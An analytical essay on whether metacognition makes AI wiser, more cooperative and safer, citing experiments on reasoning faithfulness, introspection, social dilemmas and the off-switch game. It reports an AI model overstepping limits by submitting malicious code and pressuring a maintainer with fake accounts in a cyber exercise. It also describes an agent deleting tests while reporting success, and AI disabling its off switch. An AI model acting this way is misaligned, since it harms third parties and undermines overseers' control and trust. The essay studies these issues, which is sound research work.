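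| Habit | Doubt when justified | Doubt when unjustified | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always doubts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Never doubts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubts at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Responds to the evidence | 85% | 15% | 72% |

A model that always doubts would score highest on a test made up only of cases that call for doubt. If each of these cases is paired with one that doesn't, and the model must get both right to pass, a model that always doubts or never doubts passes no pairs, and one that doubts at random passes at most 25% on average. Rudnev and colleagues' interviews contain a rough human equivalent, since each person describes one disagreement in which they were wrong and another in which they were right.

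Models could still learn shortcuts, such as treating any mention of a video as proof, so the same clue should support a firm answer in some pairs but not in others. In another pair, the video might show only a figure in a coat that several employees own, while the version that warrants a firm answer has no video but does have a credible confession. Each pair also needs a third version with an irrelevant change, such as a till of a different colour.

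Scoring an agent's actions would further reduce the influence of style. Researchers could give an agent access to the shop's staff rota and email, then record whether it opened the rota before drafting a dismissal letter. The same design works for testing the agent's own conduct. If someone tells it to delete a folder, it should check before deleting it if another team edited the files yesterday, but delete it without checking if the files are temporary copies the agent made an hour ago.

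The test would still require some human agreement, but less than a full answer key would. Before testing any model, the researchers would ask a panel whether the changed fact in each pair should change the reply, and they would drop the pairs on which the panelists disagreed.

A drawback is that some of the hardest dilemmas would drop out too. For example, when a daughter has to choose between her career and caring for her sick father, wise people may disagree about which facts should change the advice. For those cases, researchers would probably have to rely on human raters, who tend to favor a humble tone. Johnson and colleagues also think that no benchmark can replace real-world experience, so they want developers to introduce such systems slowly.

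## Whether metacognition makes AI more robust, explainable and cooperative

Even a good test of wise reasoning would not show how much the skill helps a model. Johnson and colleagues base the benefits they expect on an analogy with people. Experiments on language models now directly test parts of their argument about robustness, explanation and cooperation.

### Robustness

Johnson and colleagues describe three ways a system can lack robustness. An unreliable system gives very different outputs for similar inputs, a biased one is wrong in a consistent direction, and an inflexible one does worse on new inputs. They think a wise system would detect when it was using different strategies in comparable situations, and reject those whose results varied too much. It would also look for gaps in its training data, correct for the causes of any bias, and lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations.

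Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans, and its training data included few self-employed people. A consistency check will catch the problem if the model approves one self-employed baker and rejects another with nearly the same accounts, but not if it consistently rejects every self-employed applicant. To detect this second problem, the model would have to work out what its training data lacked, and a language model normally can't look at that data while it answers.

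According to Liu and colleagues, models also have particular trouble predicting how hard a task will be when it is difficult or unlike their training. Yax and colleagues' models likewise fell back on the consistency of their answers when the subject was new. Monitoring is therefore weakest where Johnson and colleagues most need it. The analogy with wise people hides this weakness because it assumes that monitoring works.

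Some systems use a model's self-monitoring in practice. Liu and colleagues describe work by Trinh and colleagues, who measured how reliably each model's confidence predicted its accuracy and used this to help choose between models. In another study, a probe trained on a model's internal signals improved decisions about when to use tools. In both cases, something outside the model acted on the signal.

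Models are less good at acting on metacognitive information themselves. In Gu and colleagues' study, models often detected a missing fact and answered anyway. In Sun and colleagues' study, agents often came across the right answer early in runs that ended with a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence led to poor decisions in agent tasks, and that models did not get better at predicting success as they became familiar with a task. Other research in the survey found that models are poor at dividing limited effort between problems, including deciding when to give up on one.

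Liu and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors while reviewing them. In another study, models grew more certain as a debate went on, until both sides gave themselves a high chance of winning, though only one could win. The case that metacognition makes AI more robust is therefore good for systems in which a developer connects a tested signal to a specific action, such as handing the task to another model, but much weaker for a model left to notice and fix its own problems.

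### Observed reasons and invented reasons

Johnson and colleagues argue that justifying a decision requires metacognition, so wise AI would probably be easier to explain. They describe two views of what people do when they give their reasons.

On one view, people observe at least some of the strategies that guide them. Daphne, the cardiologist, notices that she doesn't understand the symptoms, becomes less confident as a result, and can later say so. She only has to decide which of her observations are worth reporting.

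The psychologist Nick Chater, a co-author of the 2026 article, defends the other view, that the mind is "flat" and has no hidden store of reasons to observe. On this view, people see what they have done and infer a plausible cause, much as they would for someone else. The invented reason may be false but still useful, because it constrains what the person does next. If Willa tells her children that she divided the money equally because equal treatment matters most, she will find it harder to favour one of them next year.

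The two views imply different goals for engineers. If reasons can be observed, developers can try to make a model's explanations more faithful to the process that produced the answer. If people only ever invent reasons, Johnson and colleagues say, developers can at most hope to make the invented reasons more useful. But both views are about people, and a machine might fit neither. Researchers have a big advantage with machines, since they can alter a model's reasoning or internal activity and see what happens to its explanation.

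*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one, researchers cut short a Claude model's written reasoning, reworded it or inserted a mistake. If the final answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. Another kind of test plants a hint in the question, such as the user's own opinion, and checks whether a model that follows the hint admits it. One comparison using such hints found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only hints about the user's opinion and one set of exam questions.

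Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is a model that contradicts itself when a question is reversed. For example, it might answer "no" both when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments looks like a justification for an answer the model was going to give anyway. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were still not entirely faithful.

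An explanation can also be accurate but leave out something that matters. A loan model's explanation might correctly cite an applicant's low income but omit that the postcode counted too. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the reasoning to monitor the model. The research found that monitorability varied sharply between model families.

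Cash and Oppenheimer reported that GPT-5 can describe the weights behind its decisions about as well as people can. This result fits either view. The model may have had some access to its own weighting, or it may have guessed well about what usually matters in such decisions. If Chater is right, matching people is not a very high standard.

### Can a model notice its own internal states?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested for observation more directly. The paper sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That causal influence must also be internal to the network, so a model that infers what it was thinking from its own earlier words does not count. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it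 is in that state before or while it reports it.

The fourth condition rules out an easy way to pass. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may start with "I am thinking about" and finish with that word. Lindsey therefore told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. To say yes, a model needs some sign that its state is unusual.

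To create the injected thought, he recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activity during the question. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it noticed an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the thought. When the injection's strength and position in the network were set to the values that worked best, Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time.

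In another experiment relevant to the dispute about reasons, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have checked that activity, which is consistent with the first view. But Lindsey had planted the intention it claimed, so a report based on real observation can still be false.

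Lindsey stresses that models usually fail, and that they may embellish what they detect. For example, when Opus 4.1 called a thought "overly intense", nobody could check the description. He also doesn't show directly that models meet the fourth condition. Both Opus models are much older than today's best models, and the most capable models he tested generally did best.

Some models detect more than they report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it read the earlier part of a conversation. The model reported detecting nothing, but its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage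 points.

The low rate of false alarms suggests that the document did not simply encourage the model to say yes to everything. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had used. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, but perfect identification would require about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) addresses a similar problem in its grading instructions. If the model says it did not notice a thought but then names the right word, the reply counts as a failure, because the injection may have made the model produce the word without detecting anything unusual.

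These experiments give good reason to think that language models don't always invent their self-reports. But models may be able to observe only a small part of their own activity. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the activity patterns that models could report or control covered far fewer dimensions than their activity as a whole. Noticing a strange concept is also much simpler than explaining the reasons for advice. If a model tells Willa that it recommended equal shares because her daughter had lived rent-free, she can learn more by removing that fact from her question and asking again than by asking the model whether it is sure of its reasons.

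### Wise deliberation and cooperation in people

Johnson and colleagues think cooperation depends on understanding what others will do, exchanging information they can trust and making promises they can believe. People imagine themselves in each other's place, check whether a source has been right before, and keep promises partly from shame, guilt and concern for their reputation. Metacognition helps when these methods conflict, for instance when someone with an excellent record has something to gain from lying. The analogy between people and machines is weakest for promises because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, an AI may not share the emotions that make people's promises credible. They add that an AI might also overestimate what its human partners can do.

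Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017), in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, used a public goods game to test the part of the argument that concerns humans. Four strangers each get 40 cents and can put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 80 cents. But each cent a player contributes returns only half a cent to that player, so someone who keeps all 40 cents while the other three contribute everything gets a dollar.

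In the first of three studies, the researchers told some of the 634 participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten, and gave the rest no instruction. They also measured how wisely each person had reasoned about a recent conflict with a friend. Among people with low wisdom scores, those told to wait contributed less, though this result was borderline significant. Among high scorers, those told to wait contributed slightly more, but that increase could easily be chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

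In the second study, 547 people were told to think about the game either in the first person or in the third person, using their own names. Those who took longer to decide contributed less in the first-person group but not in the third-person group. The third study, with 464 people, found the same pattern when the survey pages carried a banner reading "here and now" or "bird's-eye view". The effects were small to moderate, between 0.17 and 0.44 standard deviations.

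This supports the idea that perspective changes how people use time to think, but people in the second study chose how long to take, so slow deciders may have differed from quick ones in other ways. Telling people to wait in the third study had no significant direct effect on contributions under either banner.

Deliberation may also do less to make people selfish than psychologists thought, which would leave wisdom a smaller problem to solve. Grossmann and colleagues started from earlier findings that people are generous by instinct and become selfish when they deliberate. But *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* notes that a replication with 21 experiments failed to confirm that time pressure makes people more cooperative. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, people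 who had to decide within ten seconds gave an average of 6.31 of their 10 tokens, and those who had to wait gave 6.43.

### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

If deliberation made people selfish, reasoning models might have the same fault. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models a similar game in which they had to contribute everything or nothing. They ran it 100 times with each model:

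| Developer | Ordinary model | Cooperated | Reasoning model | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Making GPT-4o reason in 15 steps cut its cooperation rate from 96% to 33%. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

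The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. GPT-4o wrote its own steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that gives itself that instruction will probably keep its money no matter how long it reasons.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game in which seven copies of a model could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens per round, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3), while o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 as the researchers raised its reasoning setting, although contributions at the highest setting varied widely. Yet it earned less, averaging 37 tokens a round at the highest setting,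 below the 40 that each copy would have received if nobody had contributed or punished.

Newer studies also suggest that reasoning is not the main cause. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%.

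Reasoning seems to help models understand the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating is the best choice even for a selfish player. Three recent reasoning models cooperated every time, unlike the ordinary models. A model that understands the incentives will cooperate or exploit others, whichever benefits it more, unless it has some other aim.

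In that case, developers can change the incentives. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas. The five newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning, which is the correct choice under that instruction in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Together, the six models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Showing players each other's past behaviour raised this to only 23% to 32%, but letting them delegate their moves to a third party raised it to 70%, and letting them agree on binding payments for particular actions raised it to 80%. Changing the rules therefore produced much of the cooperation that Johnson and colleagues hope to get from metacognition.

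### What if everyone did this?

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tried changing the models' reasoning instead of the rules. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource, such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch fish and discuss the results, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons.

If each copy takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the stock recovers completely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers only to 80. Another month at that rate leaves 20, which doubles to 40, and in the third month the copies empty the lake. For eight of the 13 models in the main comparison, the resource lasted less than two months on average. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for the full year in only 53% of runs.

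The researchers then used universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they plan to. It added about four months to average survival, a large gain. But the researchers told the models the answer to that question, that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, so the prompt gave them the sustainable limit as well as the moral idea.

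Models that were better at calculating the limit themselves lasted longer in the original simulation, so giving models the limit might have helped a great deal on its own. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some models only the limit and others only the question. Discussion also mattered, since the models that had done reasonably well overused the resource by 22% more without it.

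Thinking about everyone also works best when everyone acts alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Six of nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate with someone who will make the same choice, because the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect.

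GovSim's five agents are copies of one model, so asking "what if everyone did this?" comes close to predicting what the others will do. Real groups are more varied. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. The similarity study also found this kind of cooperation very difficult with more than two players.

The experiments support perspective-taking more than deliberation as a way to make AI cooperative, since longer thinking has no consistent effect on cooperation in people or models. But taking another player's perspective can also help a model exploit that player. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and often wrote about trust and reputation. It never cooperated in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the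 time in the last round.

*Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, a study of people, similarly distinguishes rational deliberation, which aims at one's own profit, from empathic deliberation, which considers the other person's feelings. It cites experiments by Batson and colleagues in which encouraging empathy increased cooperation. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, Gemini 3 Pro may have been good at perspective seeking, but viewpoint balancing also requires giving some weight to the other side's interests.

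### People who take advice from AI

Cooperation between a person and an AI often means combining their judgements. Liu and colleagues report that a model's metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, can help users decide when to rely on it. A less accurate model can even be more useful than a more accurate one if its sensitivity is high.

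Suppose a doctor reads scans correctly 70% of the time. Adviser A is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, so she does best to follow it every time, and the pair are right 80% of the time. Adviser B is right 75% of the time, and it accurately states 95% confidence on half the scans and 55% on the other half. If she follows B on the first half and trusts herself on the rest, the pair are right (95 + 70) / 2 = 82.5% of the time.

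This depends on the doctor and Adviser B having different weaknesses. If the doctor also struggles with the scans that Adviser B finds hard, and gets only 60% of them right, the pair's accuracy drops to 77.5% and Adviser A is the better choice. Adviser B is better only if she gets more than 65% of those scans right. Users also have to respond appropriately to the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues report that better sensitivity and more faithful expressions of confidence make people think a model is more accurate, which isn't the same as making the pair more accurate.

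The advantage also disappears if the doctor stops checking Adviser B's answers and follows it on every scan. She would then be right 75% of the time, less often than with Adviser A. Before the self-driving Uber crash in Tempe, the employee supervising the car had repeatedly looked away from the road. One crash can't show how common such inattention is, but an adviser that is nearly always right gives people little reason to keep watching and little practice at judging the cases it leaves to them.

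AI might instead strengthen people's own monitoring. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to conversations of similar length with a language model, about either intellectual humility or an unrelated subject. In the humility conversations, the model explained the idea, had people apply it to examples, and asked them for situations from their own lives, while questioning their assumptions.

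On a seven-point questionnaire, humility rose by 0.26 points in the first group and 0.07 in the second. The difference of 0.19 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, was just as large two weeks later. Immediately after the conversation, 14.5% of the first group had improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the second. The effect did not differ detectably between political groups.

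That is a good result for one conversation, since earlier courses, including five weeks of philosophy, had done little to raise general humility. However, people who have just been taught why humility is good may also have learned which answers sound humble. Rudnev and colleagues found that general humility scores can be only weakly related to what people report doing in actual disagreements. In addition, the language model in this experiment was a tutor following a lesson plan, so the study doesn't show that people become humbler by using an AI that admits its own doubts. A direct test would have people work with such an AI for several weeks, then test, without it, how well they judge which of their own answers to check.

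## Whether metacognition makes AI safer

Johnson and colleagues make two claims about safety. The modest one is that metacognition would prevent ordinary failures, such as bad tax advice from a system that should have recognized that it didn't know enough to advise. The bolder one is that wise reasoning could supplement, and perhaps replace, efforts to give AI particular values. Evidence for the modest claim gives little support to the bolder one, because a system can be very good at catching its own mistakes while pursuing a bad goal.

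### Ordinary failures

Johnson and colleagues think the main danger for now is that systems people rely on will fail them. Their examples are a shoddy surgical robot, incompetent tax advice and a biased parole algorithm. They expect well-calibrated confidence to direct attention to the most likely risks. They also expect a system to anticipate failures better if it has an accurate picture of its own abilities.

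In the tax example, suppose a model prepares 1,000 returns and makes a mistake in 50. If 35 of those mistakes are in the 100 returns where its confidence is lowest, an accountant who corrects only those 100 cuts the number of faulty returns from 50 to 15. Checking 100 returns at random would catch about five. Metacognition has its best record so far in arrangements like this, where a person acts on the model's confidence.

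The parole algorithm is a harder case. Developers can't observe who commits crimes, so they might train it to predict who gets arrested. If police patrol one district much more than another, its residents will face more arrests for the same behaviour. The algorithm could be perfectly calibrated about arrests and still overestimate how dangerous those residents are. Its confidence scores would not reveal the problem, because its predictions about arrests would keep coming true. Somebody has to question the goal itself by asking whether arrests are the right thing to predict.

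### Wise strategies instead of the right values

Johnson and colleagues define AI alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their human users intend. They say people worry about alignment because goals that developers fix in advance are likely to be wrong or to go out of date, and because a powerful AI that aggressively pursued the wrong goal could be hard to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the danger with an AI that maximises paper clips by converting the Earth, including people, into them.

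Johnson and colleagues accept the worry but doubt that alignment can fully answer it, because it is unclear whose values an AI should have. Some people want a chatbot only to give accurate information, while others also want it to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Cultures and religions differ over how to weigh happiness against liberty. Even people who agree that well-being is what matters may disagree about whether to raise the average or the total. A country of 10 million people with an average well-being of 8 has a lower total than one of 12 million with an average of 7 (80 million against 84 million). An AI advising on population policy would have to favour one or the other.

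Even if people agreed on which values AI should follow, today's values may be wrong. An AI that served majority opinion in 1900 would have opposed votes for women in most of the world. Johnson and colleagues fear that aligning AI to current values would fix them in place and stall social progress.

Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest engineering wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment". One part of this is to align AI with the right strategies rather than the right values. Their example is a bias toward inaction when any one norm counts an action as harmful. The other part is to treat AI as a new kind of agent within institutions such as governments and markets, which already let people with different values live together by channelling their interests in useful directions. People and AI systems would keep adjusting their principles and their judgements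 about particular cases until the two fit, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

### The values inside the strategies

This plan still requires someone to decide whose values count. Viewpoint balancing requires deciding whose interests to weigh, and people disagree about whether to include animals or people not yet born. Epistemic deference requires choosing experts, and on a question about a child's schooling, one family would defer to a psychologist and another to a priest.

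The bias toward inaction has the same difficulty. Suppose an AI consults ten norms, each of which independently conflicts with 10% of possible actions, and refuses any action that conflicts with at least one. Only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of actions conflict with none, so the AI would refuse 65% of requests. To be useful, it would have to ignore some norms or discount minor conflicts. Metacognition could help it learn which norms exist, but not how much weight each deserves.

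The plan still has advantages. People who disagree about a verdict often accept the rules of the trial, and it may likewise be easier to agree that an AI should consult those affected than to agree on what it should decide. Institutions also have a practical advantage, since a parliament can repeal a law more easily than a developer can find and remove a value in a network's weights. Strategies and institutions could reduce the number of values that developers have to settle in advance, but not to zero, so they are much easier to defend as an addition to alignment than as a replacement for it.

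### Doubt about one's own goal

There is also a formal argument that one kind of humility, doubt about the goal itself, makes AI safer. It comes from work on designs that follow three principles, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

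*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an AI would let a person switch it off. In the game, the AI is considering an action. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person is a perfect judge, she will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, it is worth

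0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

Waiting is still the best option. The result changes as the AI becomes surer that the action is good:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With the imperfect judge, the AI waits only when its confidence is between 33% and 89%. Above 89%, it bypasses her because it expects her mistakes to lose more value than her corrections save. Below 33%, it switches itself off.

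Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. An AI that is certain of the action's value has reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information. The AI learns from being switched off that the action would have been bad, and by its own standards it is better off stopped.

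This works only if the AI treats the person's choice as evidence. If it assumed the switch was triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1 (half of −2), which is worse than stopping.

In the game, calibration directly affects safety. An AI that is 95% confident in actions that are good only 60% of the time will act without asking and lose 2 points on average, whereas waiting for the imperfect judge would have gained 3.2. Its goal is what is best for her, so the harm comes entirely from its overconfidence.

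### Objections to the off-switch argument

The most basic objection is that the AI in the game is already trying to maximise the person's utility, and, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, nobody knows how to ensure that. An AI that wanted paper clips could be deeply unsure how many it would produce and still have no reason to let anyone switch it off. The game therefore shows what humility adds once an AI already cares about the right people, but it can't support replacing alignment with humility.

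Another objection is that an AI's deference fades as it learns. After years of watching someone, it might be 99% sure what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that she may still know something about the world that the AI doesn't. An assistant that knew her tastes perfectly could still book a restaurant without knowing, as she does, that half the diners there fell ill last week. But the AI will defer for this reason only if it takes that possibility seriously, so it needs to doubt its knowledge of the world even when it is sure of her wishes.

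People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses that the AI can't always trust the person to be rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Milli and colleagues that takes this further. When people are imperfectly rational, an AI with a good model of their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. For the original result to hold, the paper adds, the AI's doubt about its objective must be calibrated, and the AI must regard the person as rational enough for her interventions to be informative.

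Some replies treat human error as a reason to build doubt into AI. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only partly rational, the AI must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone. It concludes that developers shouldn't build AI on models that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty isn't always sufficient, and the table shows how a small amount can be too little.

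*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have reason to disable its off switch even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational, if that person can't see everything the AI sees. For example, an AI at a plant might read a pressure gauge that the operator can't see. The gauge shows that closing a valve would prevent an explosion. Without that reading, the operator would expect closing the valve only to halt production, so she would sensibly block it. An AI that shares her goals and can predict her decision will close the valve without asking. Showing her the reading could help, but she would have to understand it and believe it, and both become harder as AI systems come to know more than the people who oversee them.

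Finally, an AI may not need to doubt its goals to accept correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a scheme by Nayebi that ranks an AI's objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets the criteria for accepting correction, without relying on uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its method can apply to any goal. If such methods work in practice, humility about goals would be useful but not essential.

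All these results describe idealised agents that assign a value to each outcome and choose the best option. Developers train current language models on text and rewards, without building in an explicit list of what the user might want and how probable each item is. A model that outputs "I'm not sure what you want" may or may not act like the AI in the game.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of Johnson's co-authors, has proposed a design that uses doubt differently. His Scientist AI would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the data. Another would answer questions by drawing on many theories, weighted by how well the data support them. Bengio hopes it could speed up research and also act as a guardrail for AI agents by blocking any proposed action it estimates is too likely to cause harm.

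To see what the doubt contributes, imagine that an agent wants to install an update at a water company. Three theories about the company's network fit the evidence:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The update is routine | 70% | 0.1% |
| The update conflicts with older software | 25% | 1% |
| The update disables a safety valve | 5% | 40% |

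A guardrail that relied on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. One that averaged over all three theories would estimate it at 0.07% + 0.25% + 2%, or about 2.3%. If the limit is 1%, only the first would approve the update.

In the off-switch game, doubt gives an agent a reason to wait for a person. In Bengio's design, it keeps the system from relying on a single convenient theory. Both depend on how well the system judges its own uncertainty. If the system had never considered the safety valve, the average would have been about 0.3% and the update would have gone ahead. This weakness is serious because models' confidence on unfamiliar subjects tends to reflect how consistent their answers are more than how accurate. People also have to define harm for the guardrail and set a limit on acceptable risk. And there would still be demand for systems with goals, so the safety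 value of a system without them depends on whether companies put it between their agents and the world.

### Wisdom without good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses this thesis to argue that wisdom won't emerge from intelligence alone and that engineers have to build it in. His example is a coding agent that, when told to clean up a repository, deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang proposes adding a layer above such a system to check, before the system acts, how far ahead and for whom it is considering consequences, and which losses would be irreversible. The layer would escalate hard cases to people and leave any change of values under human control. *Architectural Wisdom* is a position paper and does not test the design.

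But the thesis also weakens the hope that wisdom would bring good goals with it. If wisdom consists of metacognitive strategies, a con artist can have most of it. He knows which lies he can't sustain (intellectual humility) and asks a friend in banking how transfers work (epistemic deference). He imagines what his elderly victim fears most, and plans what to do in case her son rings while he is there. Viewpoint balancing is the only one of the six strategies that might hinder him, but he could equally well use it to keep his accomplices happy. It could hinder him only if he gives the victim's interests some weight for their own sake.

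Defenders could say that the con artist isn't truly wise, since most theories of wisdom include concern for others. But engineers would then have to produce that concern as well as the strategies, and producing concern for others is the alignment problem.

Johnson and colleagues say only that wise AI might share wise people's concern for the common good, and the evidence supports their caution. In people, some of the link between wisdom and this concern comes from the way psychologists measure wisdom, since raters give credit for seeking compromise and for caring whether a conflict ends. In the public goods experiments, people who reasoned wisely mostly avoided becoming less generous when they deliberated, but did not become clearly more generous. This is what we would expect if metacognition protects existing concern for others. Most people have some of that concern because of their upbringing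 and emotions such as guilt, whereas any concern a machine has comes from its training.

The two could still go together in language models for a different reason. These models learn from human writing, where careful, humble reasoning probably appears more often alongside decency than alongside fraud, so training a model in one might strengthen the other. Researchers could test this guess by training a model only on wise reasoning about neutral subjects and checking whether it treats people better.

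Better self-monitoring also carries a risk, because a system that can judge how its behaviour looks to others might use that ability to avoid oversight.

### A judgement that did not stop an attack

An incident in July 2026 shows that an accurate judgement may do little to make an AI safer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

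In the worst of these cases, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so the investigators wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had understood they were real.

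To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model carry on in a simulator with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

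After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It kept attacking anyway. Even with all 16 edits it continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. (Developers would normally put such a rule in the model's instructions, where it might carry more weight.)

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

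All the models often attacked without mentioning possible harm in their written reasoning, so it would be too simple to say that Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong and went ahead. Harm came up in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did consider that the maintainer might be a real person, it often argued itself out of the idea. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable and other routes looked blocked, so this route must be allowed.

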